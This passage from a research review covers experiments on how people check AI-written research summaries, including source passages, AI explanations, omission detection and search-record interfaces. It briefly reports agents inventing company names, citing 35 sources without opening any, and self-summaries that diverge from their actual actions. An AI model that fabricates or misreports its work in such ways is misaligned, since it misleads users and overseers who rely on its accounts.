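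| | Claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Correct claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90 | 22 | 2 | 76% |
| Warning on wrong claims | 75 | 7 | 2 | 91% |
| Warning on random claims | 75 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 68.3% |

Both warnings reduce acceptance by the same amount, so a questionnaire might record the same fall in trust. But the random warning reduces over-reliance only slightly and causes much more under-reliance. The same reasoning applies to features that raise trust. References help if they persuade an overly suspicious reader to accept correct claims, and do harm if they persuade a trusting reader to accept wrong ones. We can't tell from Li and Aral's figures which happened more often.

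Li and Aral's participants read short answers about public policy, and Spatharioti and colleagues' participants compared cars, so neither study tested researchers judging a literature. A doctoral student has more at stake and usually knows more about the subject, but also has far more citations to check. Highlighting is also harder to apply to research. A program can colour a single cargo measurement red, but a claim such as "most studies find a benefit" depends on many papers, including any that the search missed.

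A summariser would also need to decide which sentences to mark. It could run the kind of automatic check that auditors use, but the automated judge in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit agreed only moderately with people. Such a check would mark some sound sentences as doubtful and miss some unsupported ones. Readers might then assume that unmarked sentences were safe, as participants in the prescribing experiment seem to have done when the software failed to give an alert.

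## Checking AI answers with source passages or AI explanations

A reader who doubts a claim in an AI summary can look for it in the paper, but this is slow. A tool can speed this up by showing the passages that best match the claim, or by having a language model explain why the claim is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested how well people catch mistakes with each kind of help.

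### The CSIRO experiment

The researchers recruited 162 US adults online and randomly assigned 54 to each of three groups. Participants judged whether 15 answers, which an AI system had extracted from three articles, were correct. The articles covered research on threatened animals and came from The Conversation, a website for general readers. Each article had five answers, one each for the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

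The model (GPT-OSS 20B) got all 15 answers right, so the researchers had it write a second set that was plausible but wrong. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. For example, one study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, took place in Scotland, but the wrong answer was "Alberta, Canada". The study's main finding was that leaving carrion out for predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

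One group could read and search the full article. The second saw three paragraphs from it, which a program picked with BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query. The query was the field's name plus the answer under test. For "Alberta, Canada", the program would look for words like "location" and "Alberta". If the article never mentioned Alberta, the reader might get three paragraphs that didn't say where the study took place, and would have to decide whether that meant the answer was wrong. The false main finding would be easier to catch, because words like "feeding" and "breeding" would probably bring up the paragraphs with the real figures.

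The third group saw an explanation from the same model that had written the answers. The researchers gave the model the article and the answer, and instructed it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why they were incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations. They told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", so participants had some reason to treat a defence of the answer as an independent check.

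| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

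Irons and colleagues show accuracy on the wrong answers only in a chart, but the other figures are enough to estimate over-reliance. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers that a group accepted and $q$ the share of wrong ones. Then

$$\text{acceptance}=0.7p+0.3q \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}=0.7p+0.3(1-q)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $p$ and leaves

$$q=\frac{\text{acceptance}-\text{accuracy}+0.3}{0.6}$$

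For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The estimates are approximate because 30% was an average and the researchers excluded some responses.

People with explanations accepted wrong answers more than twice as often as people with the full article, and about three times as often as people with passages. Even so, overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), because the explanation group made up for the errors it missed by rejecting hardly any correct answers. It was also just as confident as the other groups.

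People shown source passages took 28% less time per judgement than people shown the full article, and their accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Irons and colleagues call this accuracy comparable, which is fair, although a study with groups of 54 could easily have failed to detect a small loss. The passage group's main weakness was under-reliance on the AI, as they rejected about one in six of its correct answers.

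The explanation group also trusted the AI's answers more, even though the error rate was the same for everyone. But the group rated the explanations about as trustworthy as the other groups rated the article or the passages.

### Longer answers

Irons and colleagues then separated simple answers (locations and technologies) from those that combined several facts (threats, findings and recommendations). The three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers. On answers that combined several facts, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

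Explanations and passages led to different errors on longer answers. The explanation group accepted even more of these answers than the full-article group did, while the passage group accepted fewer. Three paragraphs may not contain everything in a list of threats, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't confirm the whole answer preferred to reject it. The analysis was exploratory, but it matters for research summaries because they consist mostly of findings and comparisons. Passages are probably a good way to check a sample size but a weaker way to check a statement about what a study showed.

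### What if fewer answers are wrong?

Commercial tools may make far fewer mistakes than the 30% in this experiment. Elicit, which links each piece of extracted data to quotes, tables or figures in the source, advertises 96% accuracy for details of methods, participants and interventions. Suppose that 5 of 100 answers are wrong and that each group keeps the same two error rates:

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
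|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 1.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected | 8.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 84.0% | 95.2% |

Explanations now give the highest accuracy, but accepting every answer unchecked would score 95%. The explanation group would do a lot of reading for almost no gain and still miss three of the five mistakes. The passage group would catch four of the five but also reject 15 correct answers. That is tolerable if rejecting an answer means opening the paper to check it, but harmful if it means deleting the claim.

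The rates would probably change in practice. People who rarely see a mistake might reject fewer correct answers, and they might also stop checking carefully. The CSIRO experiment tested only one error rate, so it can't show how large either effect would be.

### Explanations together with sources

The explanation group had no access to the article, so its poor results could be due to the explanations or the missing evidence. An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) helps separate these two possible causes. It had 308 US adults answer eight factual questions with an AI's help. Each AI answer was either right or wrong and came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

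| Version | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation only | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, which helps explain why people agreed with wrong answers so often. Only people who had sources agreed with correct answers more often than with wrong ones. The links all led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, unlike many citations in the audits of AI search tools. But people clicked a source for only about a quarter of the answers that included sources.

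People agreed with wrong answers only 4.6 percentage points more often when they saw an explanation than when they saw the answer alone. In the CSIRO experiment, acceptance was more than 30 points higher with an explanation than with the full article. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but much of the harm may come from giving people an explanation instead of the evidence. Even when people had the sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

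Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People were more accurate when a wrong answer came with an inconsistent explanation. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and such inconsistencies are harder to spot in a long technical text.

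Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers check claims using either AI explanations or passages from a search engine. The workers relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them explanations both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but didn't work significantly better than showing them the passages, so there is little reason yet to prefer two-sided explanations.

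### Why missing steps are hard to notice

The planted errors in the CSIRO experiment were all false statements. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared false statements with omissions. The researchers showed each of 800 people an image of a social situation, a short description, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, made one step contradict another, or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

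| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Participants who missed the error and still gave high agreement or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

Some of the 39.4% would have reported an error anyway, since 15.5% of people did so when the reasoning was sound. If people who missed the gap in the reasoning reported errors at that same rate, only about 28% noticed it, since (39.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5) ≈ 0.28. The same correction gives about 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details.

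The wording of the question may exaggerate the gap. A participant who noticed that a step was missing might not have called that a "factual or logical error", or might have thought the step too obvious to mention. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge the same question, it caught 31% of the omissions. Giving it definitions of the three types of error raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms. The researchers didn't give the definitions to human participants, who might also have improved.

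Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether omissions are harder to catch than errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges were much worse at noticing facts missing from clinical notes than facts that had been added or altered. But they also cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, catching between a quarter and a third of each. That experiment had only 20 doctors and four flawed drafts, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Doctors may also know what a message to a patient should contain, which would make omissions easier for them to notice. If so, novice researchers are more like Park and colleagues' participants than like the doctors.

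Fox and colleagues found that AI judges caught more of the notes with omissions, though still a minority, when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Asking only "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. The best judge that didn't list the facts first caught 8.3% of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. A judge that did list them caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

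A student could borrow the method by listing what an account of a trial ought to include (the number of pupils, the comparison group, the length of the follow-up) before reading the AI's version. None of these experiments tested this on people. Beginners often don't know what belongs on the list, but a supervisor or a standard reporting checklist could supply it. The fixed fields in the CSIRO experiment offer some of the same protection, because an empty "main finding" box is easier to notice than a missing sentence in a paragraph.

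### From news articles to research papers

The CSIRO experiment provides limited evidence about researchers because its participants were members of the public with little stake in the result, and its articles used plain language. A research paper is longer and may put a result in a table and its main limitation ten pages later. Passages would therefore save more time, but three paragraphs would also be more likely to leave out something important. BM25 matches words, so for a claim that later school start times improved exam results, it would favour paragraphs containing those words. A paragraph about the schools also hiring more teachers might not rank in the top three.

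The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had opened too little of the evidence, so the results only show what happens when people look at it. Ordinary users often don't. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people checked about one cited answer in ten. A reader who used passages to check a tenth of the claims in a summary, and accepted all the others, would accept about 92% of the wrong ones (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.19). At that rate of checking, offering passages instead of whole papers would barely change how many wrong claims the reader accepts.

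The poor result for explanations may not apply to every AI check either. These explanations came from a small model instructed to defend the answer. A stronger model instructed to look for mistakes might help readers find them. Irons and colleagues don't report how many explanations opposed a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether people resisted persuasive explanations or rejected wrong answers mainly when the explanation also opposed them.

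The best evidence from experts working with real papers is encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared data extracted by a Claude model and verified by a human reviewer with data collected entirely by people, across six systematic reviews. The AI-assisted data were 91.0% accurate and the human-only data 89.0%, and the AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The accuracy figures describe the finished data, so they don't show what share of the model's mistakes the reviewers caught. Unlike someone reading a prose summary, the reviewers also had a defined list of items to extract.

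Missed items were the most common error with both methods. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in models extracting data from clinical trials without that help. What the models extracted was mostly right, but they left out key information. Attaching source passages to the extracted data would do little to reveal such gaps, because a missing item has no passage.

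Suppose an AI summary of the literature says that a trial of later school start times improved exam results, but the passage beside it reports only that pupils slept longer. The reader can see that the passage doesn't support the claim. But the passages come only from papers that the search found, so they can't reveal a trial that it missed.

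## Interfaces that show how the search was done

To notice that a paper is missing, readers need to know how the tool searched. Commercial search agents show some of their progress, but *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that even frequent users struggled to follow it.

They asked eight such users to give their preferred agent a task and say aloud when they would want to step in. One person using OpenAI's Deep Research could see it switch between searching and reading, but not what it was searching for or reading. Others couldn't tell how far the research had got, or how one step led to another. One user sometimes noticed an agent going off course but could only "watch helplessly". To trace a conclusion in the finished report, users had to find the right source and then the right passage in it, which another user called "very cumbersome". Two of the eight had experience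 developing search agents, so inexperience is unlikely to explain all these complaints.

*HiPaper* (2026), which describes another literature tool, similarly reports that researchers wanted to keep control of the search and preferred to screen papers themselves, using titles, venues, keywords and citations.

### Inside InterDeepResearch

Pan and colleagues built a search agent with three linked views. The first looks like a chat where the agent briefly explains each step before taking it. The second is a graph with a box for each step, coloured blue for searches, green for pages the agent opened and red for notes it wrote. A solid line between two steps means one used information from the other, while a dashed line shows only their order. The third view holds the full search results, pages and notes.

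For the school question, a user might see a blue box containing the query "later school start times exam results", several green boxes for pages, and a red box for a note that draws on two of those pages. Clicking the note shows its text and the matching step in the other views. A user could also compare the search results with the green boxes by hand to find results the agent never opened. Pan and colleagues don't describe a feature that lists these automatically.

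The user can stop the agent at any point, quote something it has collected, and send new instructions. Selecting a sentence and clicking "Trace" starts a second agent, which follows the graph back to the original page. This saves a lot of clicking, although some participants disliked the wait. The second agent uses a language model, so it might choose the wrong passage, and it can only trace a sentence to material the first agent collected.

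Pan and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented recruiter, Alice, who wants to find Chinese founders in a start-up programme's latest intake. She sees that the agent is gathering names haphazardly, stops it, and tells it to find a complete list of companies first. Later she notices repeated "file not found" errors, checks the list, and finds that the agent has made up company names. A citation check might have caught the invented companies, but not the haphazard search. However, Alice intervenes because she is experienced and suspects that a complete list exists, and a newcomer might see nothing wrong with the same queries.

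In the first part of the evaluation, the agent ran without user involvement on two sets of test questions and did about as well as leading systems. This shows that the agent works, but it doesn't test the interface. In the second part, 15 frequent users of search agents tried the system on one task from a list and one of their own. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.80 on average for making the research process clear, 4.40 for letting them steer it and 4.27 for helping them find their way around the material.

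The study had no comparison group, and participants could compare the system with their usual tools only from memory. Pan and colleagues also didn't plant errors or test whether people noticed a poor search. One participant "gradually built trust" while working with the agent and felt quite confident that the final report was truthful. That confidence may have been justified, but someone who was over-relying on the system could have said the same thing.

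*Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) described Deep Cognition, a search agent that also shows its steps and lets users interrupt, before Pan and colleagues called InterDeepResearch the first system of its kind. Ye and colleagues did compare their system with others, and users rated it 20.0% higher than the strongest competitor for transparency and 8.8% higher for whether the results were worth the effort. They also report large gains on difficult research problems, which suggests that steering an agent can improve its answers. These results don't show whether users can tell when an answer rests on a poor search.

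### A collection that users know in advance

In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) describe their tool for policy and development research. AVA searches only a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports, so users know where it will look before they ask anything.

While AVA works, it shows a rough description of the search, such as "Thinking through 186 sections and 10 images". Clicking a citation in the answer opens a short preview, and a second click opens the report at the cited page with the relevant text highlighted. Before the answer appears, another model estimates how many of the answer's claims have direct support and how far the sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA replies that it doesn't know, gives a reason and suggests other questions.

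These features show users much more about the evidence than about the search. The line of text gives the number of sections, but the interface as described doesn't list the queries or the reports that AVA considered and left out.

Karnatak and colleagues interviewed 20 users of a system that 2,679 people signed up for between May and August 2025. Of the 20, 17 gave its page citations the highest rating for usefulness. They mostly checked claims that were surprising, counterintuitive or numerical, and reported no mismatches with the sources. This is a sensible way to catch a strange number, but a missing study leaves no surprising claim to check. Karnatak and colleagues also warn that people may stop checking a system that is usually right.

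The "I don't know" replies are useful but easy to misread. When the library held about 50 reports, AVA declined to answer between 40% and 70% of questions. After the library grew to more than 4,000, the figure fell below 10%. Several interviewees took a refusal to mean a gap in research, but in the early weeks it probably more often meant that the library lacked the relevant reports. The World Bank's name also reassured people that their research was complete. One policy analyst said that when citing its reports, "I don't have to think that I haven't done enough research". A student with a question about school start times would have good reason to search further, because most of the relevant studies are probably in academic journals.

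It is doubtful that AVA saves working time. Karnatak and colleagues gave a random 80% of registrants immediate access and made the rest wait. At the end, the people with access reported saving 0.6 to 0.8 fewer hours a week with AI tools than the waiting group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the abstract, the researchers nevertheless report that regular use was associated with saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week.

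That figure comes from comparing people who returned to AVA with people who used it once, and it seems to be a mistake. The estimated difference is 1.84 to 3.27 hours, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Adding the gap between the groups before the study (0.55 to 0.64 hours) gives 2.39 to 3.91 hours, but this kind of analysis is meant to remove that gap. Both groups also reported saving less time with AI at the end of the study than at the start, though the returning users' savings fell by less.

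### A trail from each claim to its evidence

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should store a trail from every claim, through the reasoning, to a passage in a source. A log of an agent's actions isn't enough, they say, because it doesn't record which evidence supports which claim. They want a reviewer to be able to check the report without rerunning the work, and with far less effort than it took to produce.

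They propose four measures. In this example, a report on school start times makes 10 claims with 12 citations, and its sources contradict each other on four points:

| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete trail to a source | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 9 of 12 (75%) |
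| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 30 minutes for 10 claims (3 minutes each) |

Provenance coverage does not measure how many of the relevant papers a search finds. Provenance soundness is close to the citation accuracy that earlier audits measured. Contradiction transparency is more useful for newcomers because it measures whether a report discloses conflicting findings. If three trials of later start times found better exam results and two found worse ones, a report could state that later start times "bring modest benefits" and cite only the first three. Every citation would support the claim, but the report would score badly on contradiction transparency because it hid the conflict.

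This only works for conflicts among sources that the agent retrieved. If the search missed every trial with worse results, there would be no conflicts to disclose.

The paper proposes the measures but doesn't present trials in which people used them to check reports. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a made-up case in which a system with explicit trails scores 100% on the first three. They also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's trail. Someone would first have to time experts to see whether shorter trails are quicker to check.

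*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 26 researchers. Its interface splits an AI answer and its source papers into claims and matches them up. It marks claims in the answer that have no support, and claims in the papers that are missing from the answer. Each participant edited two pieces of AI-written text, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations.

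PaperTrail significantly lowered the researchers' trust, but they didn't edit the text significantly more. They found the extra information helpful but cluttered, and they were short of time. The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, since adding "not" can be enough to correct a false sentence. Still, the result gives designers reason to doubt that more sceptical readers will check more. PaperTrail's list of omissions also covers only papers already in its collection.

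### What a search record should contain

An audit trail lets readers trace a claim back to a paper, whereas a search record would start with the question and explain what happened to the papers that were left out of the report.

Today's tools show little about how they searched. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) compared You.com, ChatGPT, Consensus, DeepSeek and Perplexity, and none of them showed which databases it had searched. The exported documents the paper describes also lacked the search date, keywords and language model version.

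Systematic reviewers routinely report details of their searches, and software can do this too. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a tool that automatically draws a PRISMA diagram, the standard chart of how a systematic review narrowed down its papers. In one review, the chart shows 3,000 records reduced to 1,341 included studies, with the number excluded for each reason. The tool also shows the user that it couldn't get the full text of 336 papers.

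A record for a student's search could be much shorter. This one is for an invented search on whether later school start times improve exam results:

| Item | Entry | What the reader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Date and software | 1 December 2026, with the model's name and version | Look for newer studies |
| Databases | Semantic Scholar only | Try an education database |
| Queries, with the new relevant papers from each | "later school start exam results" (10), "delayed start academic achievement" (6), "benefits of later school start" (2), "school start time grades" (4) | Look for missing terms or one-sided wording |
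| Number found | 184 records, or 138 without duplicates | See how much the search returned |
| Number screened | The 60 ranked highest | Ask the tool to screen the other 78 |
| Exclusions | 38 papers: 21 without exam results, 9 about university students, 8 opinion pieces | Question an exclusion |
| Number read | Of the 22 relevant papers, 9 in full, 7 as abstracts because of paywalls, and 6 not at all | Get the other papers through a library |
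| Reason for stopping | Reached a limit of four queries | Continue the search |

Suppose that the report cites the nine papers that the agent read in full and three that it knew only from abstracts. These 12 references would look respectable, but they would not show that the agent left six relevant papers unopened or that it stopped while its last query was still finding new ones. The query about "benefits" could also have tilted the selection towards positive results.

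This record gives a rough idea of what the agent may have missed, but even it wouldn't reveal the search's coverage, because nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. Of the top 60 records, 22 were relevant (37%). At the same rate, the other 78 would include about 29 more. Lower-ranked records are usually less relevant, but even a quarter of that rate would add about seven.

As far as possible, the entries should come from the program's log, because a language model's summary of its own work may not match what it did (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026, *HANSEL*). A program can easily save queries and count papers, but the reason a search stopped is harder to record. The program can log that the search reached a fixed limit, but if the model chose to stop, the only explanation may be the one it wrote. The number of new relevant papers from each query is therefore a better guide than the model's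 explanation to whether the search stopped too soon.

Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, give a good reason to record how many sources an agent reads. In their tests, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 cited an average of 35 sources per report without opening any pages, writing everything from search results. A reader who saw "35 cited, 0 opened" would probably treat the reference list very differently.

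Their main finding suggests adding an entry for the criteria the agent used to compare its options. They ran two agents 36 times in total, asking them to compare Microsoft and Alphabet. When the request emphasised long-term growth, four reports from an OpenAI model ranked Microsoft higher after allowing for risk or predictability, while two from Claude ranked Alphabet higher because it was growing faster. Similarly, a student who asks which school start time is "best" might get one answer based on exam results and another based on sleep. The study is small and concerns companies, but it shows that an agent can choose the criteria for a comparison without telling the user.

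*WisPaper* (2025) describes a search engine that shows its queries and its checklist for judging papers, and lets users edit both. Editing them is probably most helpful to people who already know what to change.

### Would anyone read the record?

Many users may not notice or read information about how a search was done. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested disclosures about the use of AI in news articles. They told their 40 participants to read each disclosure before the article below it, but six later mentioned that they had missed or skipped the disclosures in at least one session. The researchers analysed only the other 34, so the results describe people who noticed the disclosures. Readers at home would presumably miss more of them.

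All participants first read four articles without an AI disclosure. They then read eight more with either a one-line disclosure of AI's role or a paragraph that also described human checks and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, they rated their trust and could spend a token to see its source.

| Disclosure | Trust in political articles (3–15) | Trust in lifestyle articles (3–15) | Tokens spent per article |
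|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 9.9 | 0.31 |
| One line | 10.7 | 10.2 | 0.42 |
| Detailed | 10.7 | 9.2 | 0.46 |

Detailed disclosure lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. This drop is a little uncertain because the larger of the two reported test statistics has the higher p-value, which suggests a mistake. Checking rose with both kinds of disclosure, and the increase with detailed disclosure was statistically significant for political articles.

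Each check showed little, since a token revealed only the source's headline and the news organisation's logo. Participants also believed that their tokens were limited, and the articles without disclosures always came first, so some people may have saved tokens for later. In interviews, 22 participants mentioned interest in a topic as a reason for checking, and 19 mentioned trust. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone became better at judging the articles, and knowing that AI helped to write something is different from knowing how it searched.

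Long records could also overwhelm people. Zhang and colleagues examined logs from 96 web tasks, such as finding the cheapest apartment in a city. Only 25% of the steps and 42% of the page visits helped show how the agent reached its answer. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the useful pages and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms in place. In a study with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort needed for successful checks.

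The record of a literature search should include failed attempts and pages blocked by a login, because a blocked page could be a paywalled trial that would have changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues treated both as clutter, which makes sense for apartment searches. A tool could show one line above its report, such as "Read 9 of 22 relevant papers in full, didn't screen 78 results, stopped at the query limit", with a link to the full record. Many of Prajod and colleagues' participants suggested this kind of layout for news, including 8 of the 11 who preferred short disclosures.

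The search record might also just reassure people. In an experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (81% to 82% of cases) than when they didn't (77%). A list of sensible queries could similarly reassure a student who doesn't realise that the most important database is missing. However, a search record also contains facts that count against the report, such as the number of papers the agent didn't open.

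The people who most need the search record may be the least likely to open it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, although the correlation was fairly weak (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An optional record would therefore mostly reach people who were already suspicious, which is one argument for requiring users to complete a review step.

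### Designs that people liked and designs that changed their judgement

People often like transparency features, but few studies test whether these features help them judge an answer:

| Design | What people reported | What changed in their work or decisions |
|---|---|---|
| InterDeepResearch | High ratings for clarity and control | Not tested against another tool |
| AVA | High ratings for page citations | No time saved in the randomised comparison |
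| HANSEL | Less effort | Faster successful checks |
| PaperTrail | Lower trust and a cluttered screen | No significant change in editing |
| Detailed news disclosure | Lower trust in lifestyle articles | More source checks for political articles |
| Source passages | Similar trust to people with the full article | Fewer answers accepted, both right and wrong |
| Colour highlighting | Similar reliability ratings | More correct decisions on a hard task |

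The last two rows, from the CSIRO experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* and the car comparisons, have the best evidence that people's judgements changed. Both designs helped people check particular facts, but neither showed how a tool had searched. The case for search records is therefore based mainly on reasoning about what a reader would need to know.

An adapted version of the trial of partial summaries suggested earlier could test these interfaces. Half of the students given an accurate but one-sided summary would also see its search record. If the record works, they should be less sure of the summary's conclusion than the other half, or look for more papers. Other students would need to see a record of a thorough search, to check that records don't just make people doubt every summary.

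## Prompts and checkpoints meant to make users check

Users can ignore an optional search record, but some designers have built checking into the task. Their software asks users questions while they search, or pauses until they approve the previous step. How much this can increase checking depends on how often people check without it.

### How often people check unprompted

In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output.

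A follow-up message doesn't show whether a scientist opened a source. A scientist who writes "make this shorter" has followed up without checking anything. One who writes "are you sure the trial found better exam results?" is trying to check, but the reply comes from the same model, which may repeat its mistake. A scientist who opens the trial in another window and finds that it measured only sleep may not send a follow-up at all. The share of answers that the scientists checked against a source could therefore be well above or well below a third.

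The rates for different tasks suggest that many follow-ups were requests for edits. The follow-up rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, compared with 34% each for research software and for analysing evidence and theory, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Within each task, the scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more expertise. They may have been checking most carefully where mistakes were most likely, or difficult answers may need more explanation.

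A program sorted the messages so that nobody had to read the scientists' private work. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report, 许 (2026) reports other researchers' objection that this also ruled out checking the labels by hand. The scientists were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues, because researchers have to apply for the free plan they were using (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). Even so, when OpenAI surveyed 251 of them, the most common complaint was the time it takes to check and correct ChatGPT's output, which 45.4% named as a difficulty, so many of them evidently do check it.

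Most members of the public also say they check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and asked an open question about whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only a quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine or the links in the answer. The true share may be higher, because people could have left this out of their answers.

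People who say they check "sometimes" may check rarely. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people hovered over a citation for about one cited answer in ten, and someone who did that could truthfully say in a survey that they check. The survey respondents had also just answered questions about how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, which may have nudged them to describe themselves as careful.

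The reasons people gave for not checking are more useful to designers. Some used AI only for things that didn't matter, and some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool. Others wanted to save time; one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This works badly for newcomers to a field, who know little that a summary could contradict.

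Professionals may also check less as their trust grows. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of 527 accounts of AI use in scientific programming, cites a survey of knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in an AI tool scrutinised its output less.

Kelley and colleagues also showed people sample notices and let them highlight the phrases they liked and disliked. General warnings that AI makes mistakes were unpopular. People preferred instructions to verify the results, and some wanted to know how. This favours prompts that name a specific action, although people can like an instruction and still not follow it.

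### Questions about the student's own thinking

A metacognitive prompt is a question or instruction that directs people's attention to their own thinking. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025) tested such prompts on 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin, 33 of them undergraduates. The students had up to 25 minutes to research how advances in AI are affecting education, as if preparing to write an essay. They all searched with Perplexity, an AI search tool that cites its sources, and took notes in a window beside it. For 20 students, chosen at random, the notes window also displayed the prompts.

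The students thought that software generated the prompts. In fact a researcher was watching each session over Zoom and sent them by hand, following set rules:

| Prompt | When the researcher sent it | What it asked of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | At the start | To think about the qualities they wanted in Perplexity's answers |
| Monitoring | After an answer, up to three times | How well the answer matched their expectations, and whether anything surprised them |
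| Comprehension | During a pause, up to twice | Whether anything was unclear and, if so, to explore the sources or ask a follow-up question |
| Broadening perspectives | When their queries and notes kept to one viewpoint, up to twice | "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" |
| Consolidation | When they finished, or with four minutes left | To summarise the main points they had learned |

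The researchers then compared the two groups' searches. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompts had no effect.

| | With prompts | Without prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 6.20 | 4.25 | 0.053 |
| Topics the queries covered | 4.90 | 2.60 | 0.006 |
| Sources opened | 3.75 | 2.75 | 0.144 |
| Minutes spent searching | 18.2 | 16.3 | 0.636 |
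| Students who pursued an idea through follow-up queries | 80% | 50% | 0.047 |
| Students who used sources to test or add to an answer | 75% | 60% | 0.168 |

The prompts clearly increased breadth the most, since students who received them asked about nearly twice as many topics. The result for follow-up queries is less certain than its p-value suggests. It compares 16 students with 10, and an exact test, which suits groups this small, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

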